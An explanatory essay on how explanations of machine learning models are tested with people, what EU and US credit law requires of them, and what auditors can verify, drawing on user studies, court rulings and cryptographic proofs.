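In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three levels. An application-grounded test gives real users a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the explanations improve the results. A human-grounded test gives people a simplified task, so researchers can recruit participants without special expertise. A functionally grounded test involves no people and measures a substitute, such as the number of conditions in a rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the substitute.

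Two of the simplified tasks have become standard. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change in the input to change the output. For the refused applicant, any of the five pairs of changes listed earlier would be a correct answer.

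Pinto and Paquette consider both tasks rigorous tests of an explanation's faithfulness that also largely measure whether people understand it. But a forward simulation test that asks only for decisions can miss a misunderstanding. In the loan classifier example, suppose a reader sees the applicant's Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 and wrongly assumes that each entry always adds that many points to the blank file's score of −5. She will get the score wrong for the eight possible applicants who have exactly one of H and U, but she will still predict all sixteen decisions correctly.

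### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. For counterfactual simulation, they saw an explanation of the network's prediction for one input and predicted its output for an altered version. The networks had misclassified half of the inputs, so students could not do well by guessing the true class.

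The table gives the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tasks, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Income records | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
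| Prototype (a similar typical example) | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps that change the prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the gains of 11.3 and 9.5 points were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, since the table contains twenty comparisons and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no explanation helped.

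Anchors looks for a nearly sufficient set of features. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", it gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the network's positive prediction. The altered review had "teary" in its place, along with other changes, and the network classified it as negative. The students could not use the rule to predict this because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". Similarly, the loan applicant can't learn from the sufficient reason {D, Q} what would happen if she had no delinquency.

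Other studies have found that Anchors rules help people more than graphs of feature scores do. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests that if-then rules suit the way people reason. The difference may also come from the tests. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, but an earlier test by the inventors of Anchors did not. A reader who knows only that {D, Q} forces a refusal can be certain about four of the sixteen possible loan applicants. If she can skip the other twelve, she gets a perfect score, but if she has to guess, her score depends mostly on luck.

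For images, the value of an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of image classifiers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, maps of the pixels that an attribution method marked as important. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. They went through this process three times.

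One network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the network's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. For a network that classified leaves, people who had studied plain gradient maps were right 83.2% of the time in the first round, compared with 70.1% for those without maps. By the last round the gap was less than four percentage points, so the maps seem mainly to have helped people learn faster. For a network that confused two species of fox, none of the six attribution methods significantly improved people's predictions.

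Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the network used but not which features of those parts it relied on. People can't tell from a highlighted ear whether its length or its shape mattered. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. A method's score on the deletion test of faithfulness did not predict its usefulness, but the deletion test is unreliable, so this doesn't mean that faithfulness is unimportant.

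### Catching its errors

A person who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum rather than a neural classifier, so the researchers could show participants everything it did. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions. Three of the experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

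In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Most people would have done better by accepting the model's estimates.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

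Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Those participants corrected the model more, and showing them the weights no longer made a significant difference. This fits the distraction explanation but doesn't prove it, because the warning might have removed the difference whatever had caused it.

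Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each on explanations of image classifiers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training images. ProtoTree arranges these comparisons as a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one, so chance was 25%. The class names were hidden. These are the results for photographs of birds:

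| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct class chosen from four, when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every explanation method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. When the network was wrong, people who used Grad-CAM heatmaps identified the class it had predicted 53.6% of the time but found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

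More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, and others saw predictions from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Four groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar past applicants, SHAP values, Anchors rules, or counterfactuals (altered applications that would have received the other decision). None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01, though SHAP values (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came closest.

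An exploratory follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped people catch the AI's errors, though the result needs repeating. When the AI was wrong, counterfactuals seem to have multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4. When it was right, they made almost no difference. Participants nevertheless found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm earlier findings that counterfactuals of this kind improve understanding and trust.

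Results are more encouraging for concept bottleneck models, which predict through a list of named concepts. Bogani (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, reports two studies with 705 participants in total. People who used these models could make more accurate decisions than people working alone or with an AI that gave no explanation. But the benefit appeared only when they found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and interacted with the model, for instance by changing a concept to see how the prediction changed. A static list of concepts may therefore be much less useful.

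### Trusting it

Greater trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box, but their own price estimates were no better. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment, so the effect of transparency on trust may be small and unhelpful.

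The evidence of harm is clearer in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which studied people making decisions with explanations and an AI assistant. The explanation interfaces increased over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. People who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its answer and less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. People who felt they understood the system also agreed with it more. However, those who did well on an objective test of which features mattered tended to rely on the AI more appropriately. These links with trust and understanding are correlations, but they suggest that designers should test users' understanding instead of asking them to rate it.

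Kim and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that explanations raise trust. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so people might have accepted just as many wrong predictions without them. It does show that people valued the explanations, even though these had done little to help them find errors. Participants said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

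A good explanation can rightly make people trust a model less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations, including SHAP, LIME and Anchors, for biased models. The better people understood the display, the less they trusted the model. A company that chose a display by how much customers trusted the model might therefore pick the one they understood least.

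People's ratings of explanations do not establish whether they can use them. Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed why the network had made its prediction, but these ratings had no clear relationship to their success in counterfactual simulation. *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi, 2019) used 12,800 small online tasks to evaluate lists of visual features such as "animal legs". In 75% of the answers, workers judged the list consistent with the image. This is evidence that the lists were plausible, but the workers did not have to use them to predict the network's outputs or find its mistakes.

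### What a null result shows

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may be useless, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the 95% confidence interval for Anchors on income records ran from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14, which is compatible with no effect but also with a larger gain than LIME's.

Results depend on the task too. In Colin and colleagues' study, attribution maps helped people predict the network with the huskies but not with the foxes, so testing only one of them would have led to a conclusion that didn't hold for the other. Participants may also need more training than they get. Kim and colleagues' heatmap studies took about seven minutes on average, and some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

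How a study displays an explanation can also put a method at a disadvantage. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE grouped prototypes by class and hid the numbers showing how strongly each one matched, so participants did not see the network's process. The criticism is fair, but the full explanations might have been even harder to use. The ProtoTree model has 511 decision points, which pilot participants found overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked people to make only the last two decisions. In a separate check, participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they probably had trouble judging whether a prototype matched the photograph rather than following the tree. Their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's.

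No published experiment appears to have given people reasons that had been proved sufficient for a prediction. Anchors is the closest substitute, but its rules have exceptions, so its poor results do not settle whether a guarantee would help. A fair test would use short reasons and ask questions that people can answer from them, such as whether an applicant would still be refused after correcting an entry outside the reason. It would also need to check whether people wrongly assume that changing an entry inside the reason would reverse the decision.

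Most of these participants were also not experts in the task. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of approving loans at 1.83 out of 5 on average. Colin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues all accept that experts might get different results. For example, the apartment study's designers could see that the model put too much weight on bathrooms, and they used this to construct an apartment that it would overprice. They had time and knew what to look for, while their participants had to estimate one price after another.

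However, experts may not use what they learn about a model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied experts and lay people separately as they corrected or adjusted a model's concepts. The experts made fewer changes over time, which may mean they had learned how the model behaved. But they said they gave its predictions little weight and preferred their own intuition. An experienced loan officer might learn to predict the classifier perfectly and still make the same decisions as before.

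## What the law accepts as an explanation

The law in the European Union and the United States already entitles a refused applicant to an explanation, although researchers have not agreed on what makes a good one. Courts and regulators have therefore had to say what the explanation must contain. Their rules apply whether or not the score comes from a neural network, but they suit some kinds of explanation better than others.

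### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information. A court in Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her.

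The company had told CK very little, and what it did tell her was inconsistent with the refusal. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, and the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was untrue. CK needed an explanation that was faithful as well as clear.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person affected to see which data about her it used, and how. Because of the word "actually", a general description of credit scoring would presumably fail this test, and so would a convincing account of a procedure the company didn't use.

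Handing over the algorithm does not meet the test either. *Giving away the secret sauce*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, quotes the judgment as rejecting both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Erasmus and colleagues would still call the full record of a computation an explanation, even if nobody could understand it. The Court is closer to Zednik, because its test depends on what the person who asked can understand.

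NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* says people need this information to exercise two other rights, to have a human reconsider the decision and to contest it. The commentary also suggests that the explanation arguably includes how raw data become feature values and how those values become a score. A company that tried to write all this down for a large network would soon be describing every step again. It has to choose what to include, and the Court gave only one concrete suggestion about how to do so.

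The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive reason. A complete answer for the loan applicant would be that no single change would have got her the loan, but any of five pairs of changes would have. If the lender mentioned only the pair {D, Q}, it would be telling the truth, but the applicant might conclude that paying down her cards was pointless. The Court did not say that companies must give this kind of information, or that it would always be enough. CK is also entitled to know how the company used her data, and a list of changes that would reverse the decision leaves much of that out.

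Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

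### The SCHUFA scores

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to apply the same right to SCHUFA, a credit bureau that sells scores to banks, shops and other businesses. Four people had asked how SCHUFA calculated their scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter one of them received in October 2023. It listed every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the previous twelve months, with ratings for several types of data. In scores sent to the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference.

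SCHUFA's data types closely resemble the four entries in the loan example. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), they include the length of a person's credit history, use of credit, past payment defaults, and credit activity in the previous year, such as credit card applications. SCHUFA also uses general data such as date of birth, and sometimes addresses.

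On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court set aside the parts of a Dresden court's judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent the four cases back. But it also said that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. SCHUFA cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must reword two demands that the Federal Court considered too vague.

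The condition that the score was decisive comes from a December 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice, which held that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Customers rarely know how a bank used a score, so they struggled to prove this until the Federal Court made it easier. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the new approach a "lightning and thunder" rule. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows almost immediately, courts presume that the score caused the refusal.

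Hubrig nevertheless thinks the ruling does lasting damage, because people can obtain the deeper explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. The Federal Court also questioned whether the right covers the "base score" at all, since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves. Hubrig has a point, because the GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, so a court could still require it sooner. Having to wait also makes it harder to find a false entry before it does harm.

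If SCHUFA used the loan classifier, it could report that a delinquency counts for 3 points and inquiries for 2.5. It could not give a separate weight to a short history, which adds 4 points only when card use is also high. A list of Shapley values would have the form the ruling seems to call for, but it would hide the joint effect of these two features. SCHUFA would have to mention that effect to explain how it had weighed the ratings against each other. The ruling concerns scores from 2023, and SCHUFA began moving to a new score with twelve criteria in spring 2026. Hubrig argues, however, that the court's reading of the GDPR will apply to later systems too.

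### Two newer European rights

The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that the directive covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. Consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for a person to intervene, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must provide the explanation even if a loan officer also handled the file.

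Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

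A lender would also have to say whether the classifier's refusal was final or an officer could overrule it. Attribution methods can't supply this because it is a fact about the organisation. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, which included Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone invoking the article would need to check the dates in force.

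### Principal reasons in the United States

American law requires a much shorter explanation. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit has had to send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". The duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as a case study of how a legal setting can help determine what claims a faithful explanation should contain.

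An official interpretation of the regulation that implements the Act requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons. The interpretation's two example methods both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

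In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, along with much other guidance. A final rule in 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects. The rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

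The withdrawals therefore removed a statement about complex algorithms but left the duty in place. A lender still cannot excuse an inaccurate notice by saying that its network is too complicated to explain. The notice may matter even more without the effects test, since one of its original purposes was to discourage deliberate discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, which works only if they state the real ones.

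### Which two entries to name

Suppose the lender in the running example gives two reasons in each notice and chooses them by Shapley value, measured from a blank file. The notice then names the delinquency (D) and the inquiries (Q). Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a similar procedure, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

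The example comes from Shanklin and colleagues, who point out what such a notice can leave out. Correcting the entry for high card use (U), which means changing it from 1 to 0, would lower the applicant's score by 4, more than correcting D or Q. If that entry was a mistake, the notice gives her no reason to check it. But Shanklin and colleagues don't specify the lender's threshold, and if it is 0, correcting U alone would leave her score at 0.5, so the lender would still refuse her. The table compares three possible notices.

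| Notice names | Ground for choosing it | Score after one correction | Score after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and Q | Largest Shapley values | 1.5 or 2 | −1 (approved) |
| H and U | Largest effect of a single correction | 0.5 | 0.5 (refused) |
| U and D | Joint largest effect of two corrections, tied with H and D | 0.5 or 1.5 | −2.5 (approved) |

Despite the missing card entry, the Shapley notice has two advantages. It divides the joint effect of H and U between them without counting it twice, and its two entries are enough on their own for a refusal. If the applicant corrects both, she gets the loan. An applicant who received the second notice could correct both its entries and be no better off than if she had corrected one.

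But the notice is also meant to educate applicants and help them find errors, and for that purpose it matters how much a single correction changes the score. Suppose the card entry is wrong, but the applicant does not know this and only waits until the inquiries drop off her file. Her score falls to 2 and the lender refuses her again. If she had also corrected the card entry, her score would have been −2 and she would have got the loan. On her first application, correcting that entry alone would not have been enough.

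Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to treat the joint effects of several factors. The aim of dividing those effects fairly supports the Shapley notice, but the aim of showing applicants which errors affected the decision can count against it. They do not recommend instead ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because that method can miss a penalty that either of two factors is enough to trigger.

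Some think the law gives more guidance on the reference profile. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so the comparison should be with an approved applicant, preferably one who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, but their illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

For the loan classifier, two references close to the threshold produce different notices. The approved applicant with the highest score has H and U but not D or Q, and scores −1. Relative to her, H and U contribute nothing, so the notice lists D and Q. One of the next closest applicants has U and D and scores −2. Relative to that applicant, the short history (H) contributes 4 points and the inquiries (Q) contribute 2.5, so the notice lists H and Q. Both references seem reasonable, and a lender that can choose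 between them can choose which of its reasons the applicant sees.

Grouping works better here. If the lender treats H and U as one factor, that factor gets the full 4 points, and the notice lists "short credit history combined with high card use" and "past delinquency". This arguably fits the official wording best, because the network scores the combination and never scores H or U alone. The applicant would also know to check her card entry. However, the notice would leave out the inquiries, which add 2.5 points, and the lender would have to know that H and U interact, which is obvious in a network with one hidden unit but not in one with thousands. Naming all four adverse entries in her file would avoid the choice, but the applicant wouldn't know which mattered most.

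### Which kinds of explanation would pass

Of the explanations described so far, feature attributions come closest to what the German and American rules require, because they rank or weigh the inputs. Some versions would still break the rules. For example, a notice based on conditional Shapley values could cite a factor that the lender never scored but that correlates with one it did score.

A proved sufficient reason rules out that mistake, but it may leave out too much. An American notice stating only that H, U and Q were enough for a refusal would omit the delinquency, which a court could well regard as a principal reason. In Europe, the same statement would identify some of the data that mattered without explaining how they combined. Adding the contrastive reasons would help with both problems and follow the Court of Justice's suggestion about changed data.

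Rules extracted from a network face a more basic objection, because an approximate surrogate is not the procedure the lender applied. For example, a notice based on the surrogate "at least two of D, Q and H" would never mention card use, even to an applicant who could get the loan by paying down her cards. The objection does not apply if the rules are exact, or if the lender uses them instead of the network to make decisions.

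Networks that are interpretable by design have an advantage here because their parts belong to the procedure actually applied, but this advantage depends on the labels being right. If a concept called "past delinquency" also encodes other information, a notice that cites the delinquency does not accurately describe what the network scored. The loan classifier would pass easily because its formula fits on one line, and a lender could state every effect, including the joint one, in a few plain sentences.

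The European test also depends on the reader. Experiments can measure whether a person can understand how a company used her data, and people's own ratings are a poor guide to it. A company could test its explanations by giving them to customers and asking what would happen to the score if an entry changed. Customers given the Shapley list of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 would probably do badly, even though every number in it is correct.

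### Whether the decision was wrong

An explanation can meet all these requirements and still not show the applicant whether the lender was right to refuse her. SmarterArticles collects several such criticisms from 2026. Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most of the research meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so.

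The loan classifier shows why the German researchers' conclusion is plausible. Suppose the delinquency in the applicant's file belongs to someone with a similar name. The Shapley value of D is still 3, and {D, Q} is still a sufficient reason, because both describe what the network did with the file it received. Neither would change if delinquency predicted default poorly and the weight of 3 was far too high. Someone would have to compare the file with the applicant's real history to detect the first error, and check how borrowers with delinquencies have repaid to detect the second. The lender will have no repayment record for the people it refused.

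This limits what an explanation can do, but the legal right still has value. The Court of Justice requires only that an explanation enable a person to challenge a decision, not that it prove the decision wrong. An applicant who learns that a delinquency counted heavily against her knows which entry to dispute and has a reason to ask for a human review. The criticism is stronger when the fault lies in the model's weights, because she has no access to the repayment records that would reveal it. She then depends on the lender, a regulator or a court to examine the model on behalf of everyone it scores.

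## What each explanation lets an auditor or safety engineer establish

A regulator examining the lender's classifier has to check explanations without trusting the lender, and what it can check depends on its access. An auditor with query access can submit made-up applications and see how the classifier scores them. One with full access can also inspect the weights, and perhaps the training data.

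Suppose the lender states that a past delinquency (D) and recent inquiries (Q) are always enough for a refusal. With query access, the auditor can confirm the claim by submitting the four possible applicants who have both and seeing that all four are refused. If twenty other yes-or-no entries could vary, she would need over a million queries. If the other features were continuous, no number of queries would confirm the claim, so she would need the weights and a verifier. One approved applicant with both entries would refute the claim, however large the network is.

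| Explanation | Access needed to check it | Would a second auditor get the same result? | Claim it supports | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved sufficient reason | Weights and a verifier (queries can refute it) | Yes when rechecking it, but a new search may find a different reason | These features force the class | Every input with those values, within any stated limits |
| Network interpretable by design | Weights, and labelled examples to test its concepts | Yes for the arithmetic, less surely for what the concepts mean | The network computed the score this way | All inputs for the arithmetic, only tested ones for the meanings |
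| Feature attribution | Queries or weights, depending on the method | Only with the same method, baseline, settings and random samples | Each feature's score under that method | One input, and those compared with it |
| Extracted rules | Queries, or weights if the rules claim to be exact | Yes for fidelity on the same inputs, but a new extraction may give different rules | The rules match the network at the measured rate | The population tested, or all inputs if the rules are exact |

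Reproducing an explanation may establish very little. If the lender discloses its method and settings, anyone can recompute the attribution, but a match shows only that the lender followed its chosen method.

### Explanations from an interested party

Debugging is usually cooperative, because the giver and the recipient of the explanation both want a better model. But when a lender refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the lender would prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in such cases, because a prediction has many valid explanations and the provider can choose among them.

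The loan classifier has only four inputs, but its refusal of the applicant has three sufficient reasons, five contrastive reasons and at least five feature rankings, all correctly calculated. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found over 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

The provider also chooses the model, the method's settings and any reference data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ markedly even when both made the same prediction for a patient. An auditor would struggle to show that any one of these choices was wrong, since each is reasonable. The auditor faces this difficulty even when the provider does nothing improper, and a dishonest provider can also make a post-hoc explanation misleading.

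Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions herself, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups on data she chooses. She needs query access even to check whether the explanations are related to the model at all.

This advice is good for attributions and counterfactuals from the provider, but it goes too far for proofs. A lender that reports only the reason {H, U, Q} has left out the delinquency, yet an auditor with a verifier can still confirm that those three entries force a refusal. Sampling could never establish that for a large network. Explanations that the auditor computes herself can be useful too. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, a 2025 paper on hate speech detection, used attribution methods to measure how strongly classifiers relied on words connected with protected groups. For several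 methods, this measure correlated well with how unfair individual predictions were. One of the best, occlusion, removes a word and runs the model again, which is close to the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend.

### Proofs that the explanation came from the model

Lenders usually keep their models secret, so an applicant can't tell whether her explanation came from the model that refused her. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string that ties the lender to one set of weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation on secret numbers is correct without learning anything else about those numbers.

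The lender publishes its commitment before it receives any applications. It then sends each applicant a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof. The system generates LIME's random variants of the application from two random numbers, one from the lender and one from the applicant, so that the lender can't influence the explanation by picking the variants. The proof covers the model's prediction for every variant and the weighted sum that LIME fits to these predictions. Proving each step of the fitting would take too long, so the proof instead shows that the fitted sum is very close to the best possible fit.

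Yadav and colleagues tried this on networks with two layers of 16 units, using 300 variants per explanation. The lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a 13-kilobyte proof, which the applicant could check in 0.12 seconds. A second version first finds a nearby application that gets the other decision and explains the model around that point, because there is little to explain where every variant gets the same class. Its proof took 4.85 minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check. The cryptography required rounded weights, which lowered accuracy by about 1%.

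A lender could probably spend a few minutes on each refusal, but these networks are tiny. The proof also establishes only that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. For the loan applicant, a narrow neighbourhood ranked H and U first, and a wide one ranked D first. The proof shows that the lender used the width it committed to. If the lender chose that width, Bordt and colleagues' objection still applies, so it would be better for a regulator to set it.

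Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a model trained to give harmless-looking explanations. Detecting one would require a proof of training, which shows that a committed model was produced from a committed dataset by a stated procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) constructs such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines decision trees, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does so for language models. But the proof will still be valid if a lender follows its stated procedure on data full of errors.

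### Looking for a hidden cue

Safety engineers often have full access to the network and good reason to be honest, but they may not know what to look for. A network can learn to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A hospital's tag on an X-ray is one example. Such a network may do well on test images from the same source but fail on images from elsewhere.

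In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues so that they would know whether a network relied on them. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, in two collections of X-rays and one of dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class. In a normal network, no cue had this effect on more than 10% of the images.

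They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On bone-age images with the tag, plain gradients scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for normal networks. On dog breeds, they scored higher for normal networks (0.76) than for networks that relied on the tag (0.71). A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

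An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, for three of the four attribution methods, maps from networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 to maps from normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not notice a problem from the maps. These similarities are mostly weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But she would rarely have a normal network for comparison, and she couldn't tell from the difference that the problem was a tag.

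They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network relying on a cue, no warning | Network relying on a cue, warning |
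|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, explanations lowered people's willingness to recommend it only to the middle of the scale. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare different types of explanation on this task.

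Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence against attribution maps in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training images. For others, it appeared equally often on both or not at all. Five attribution methods gave the watermark a large share of the importance in every case, even for networks trained without it. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%.

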